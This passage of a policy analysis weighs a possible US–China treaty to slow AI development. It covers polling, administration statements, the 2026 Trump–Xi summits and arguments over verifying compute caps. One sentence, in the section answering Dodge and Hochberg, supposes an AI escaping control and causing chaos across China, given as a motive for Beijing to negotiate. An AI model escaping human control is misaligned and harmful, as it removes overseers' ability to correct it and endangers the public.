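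The pollsters did not ask about a treaty, though, or about scrapping more chips than China. Support for slowing down could shrink quickly once opponents described the deal as American disarmament. Voters also have little confidence in the people who would negotiate it. Only 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. If worried voters care more about AI than earlier voters cared about nuclear tests, senators will have to take their views into account. Data centres became a prominent issue in major races before the November midterm elections, which suggests at least some voters care about AI when it affects their own area.

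### Where the administration stands

Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with Beijing, said on 8 September, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This is a good argument against stopping alone, but it does not apply to an inspected limit on both countries. The Center for American Progress interprets the remark as leaving room for Chinese cooperation to change Bessent's conclusion, but acknowledges that it might not.

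Chinese state television had published what many observers took to be Beijing's conditions for the talks, which were that Washington should distinguish real security threats from ordinary technological competition and prove that any rules applied equally to American companies. The Center for American Progress argues that Washington had largely met the second condition already. The administration had used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market for weeks and had persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of another, while its secret review system exempted Chinese models that anyone can download. Although hostile to regulation, it had restricted American developers more tightly than Chinese ones because it thought the danger was real. That is a small precedent for accepting unequal limits at home, though the restrictions applied to the release of models and did not require anyone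 to give up chips.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents and an AI dialogue in November, but that the summit brought no major breakthrough. The Center for American Progress had hoped for more, including an agreed definition of a genuine security threat and a working group on pacing.

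Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump rejected global AI regulation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). By early December the talks had produced no cap on compute.

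The US government would also struggle to carry out a chip treaty if it signed one now. The Asia Society finds that no American agency combines the technical knowledge, security authority and diplomatic role that AI talks require. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, knows the most about testing advanced models but cannot regulate them. In April, the White House forced out the center's new director after four days over his previous job at Anthropic. The Asia Society finds similar gaps in China's government. It expects the talks to take at least one to two years and to produce a set of narrower measures rather than a single arms control treaty.

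### The argument that China would gain without complying

Michaela Dodge of the National Institute for Public Policy and Michael Hochberg, a physicist and chip entrepreneur, argue that a treaty would bind only one side, and opponents would probably make the same argument to the Senate. American courts enforce the law against American companies, whereas China's Communist Party is above the law and can decide that a rule does not apply. Dodge and Hochberg say that China has treated trade agreements this way, taking access to foreign markets while protecting its own. Germany violated the Versailles Treaty after the First World War, and its neighbours knew but lacked the will to respond. The Soviet Union broke arms control agreements while American institutions made the United States comply.

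They also argue that the methods of arms control don't work for AI. An inspector can count missiles, but the same AI model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with "no inspectable change in inventory". AI depends on computing time, trained models, engineers and electricity, and they think inspectors can't measure any of these well enough to enforce a ceiling. International cooperation might even spread the technology, just as some countries used training and equipment from Dwight Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme to work on nuclear weapons.

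Dodge and Hochberg would therefore deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and expertise without asking for its consent, and have the United States develop AI as fast as possible. They cite estimates that control over these inputs will last another five to ten years, and think proper enforcement could make it last ten.

The argument about unequal enforcement is serious because an American company that hid a data centre would risk lawsuits, whistleblowers and newspaper investigations, while a Chinese company acting on government orders would risk much less. Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank that studies international affairs, points out that China has built the world's most detailed AI regulations in four years, including mandatory testing of models. Beijing can clearly make its companies follow rules, but it might not enforce rules that served Washington's interests.

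The claim that inspectors can't enforce a ceiling is weaker, and it conflicts with the policy that Dodge and Hochberg prefer. They want to keep chips out of China, which also requires knowing where chips go. Their examples of smuggling and of Chinese organisations renting restricted chips through the cloud show how hard that is without access to Chinese territory, which inspectors would have under a treaty. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors working alongside staff at AI companies and data centres, questioning employees and examining the hardware. This would make a large forbidden run very hard to conceal at a known site. It would help less with unknown sites, so a treaty would still depend on searching for hidden chips.

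Dodge and Hochberg also expect China to join only if it gains a relative advantage. The Center for American Progress replies that Beijing has a selfish reason to cooperate even without trust. An AI that escaped control and caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, and Beijing probably thinks an American company is the most likely source. That fear may be enough to get China to negotiate, but a government that mainly fears American AI would be keener to inspect American data centres than to open its own to inspection.

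The President fears that China would overtake a slower America. In *America First*, mtslive responds more radically by asking whether the United States could slow down alone, since no other country can produce a frontier model. Dodge and Hochberg write that DeepSeek almost certainly trained on the output of Western models, which gives this idea some support because a rival that copies has less to copy when the leader slows down. But such a rival could still close the existing gap, which Li Gan estimates would take about a year.

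Senators who shared Dodge and Hochberg's doubts could attach conditions to the Senate's consent instead of rejecting a deal outright. Congress can also write conditions into a statute. For example, Congress could forbid sealing each further million American chips until the president certified that inspectors had counted the agreed number in China, and require a separate vote before anyone destroyed a sealed chip.
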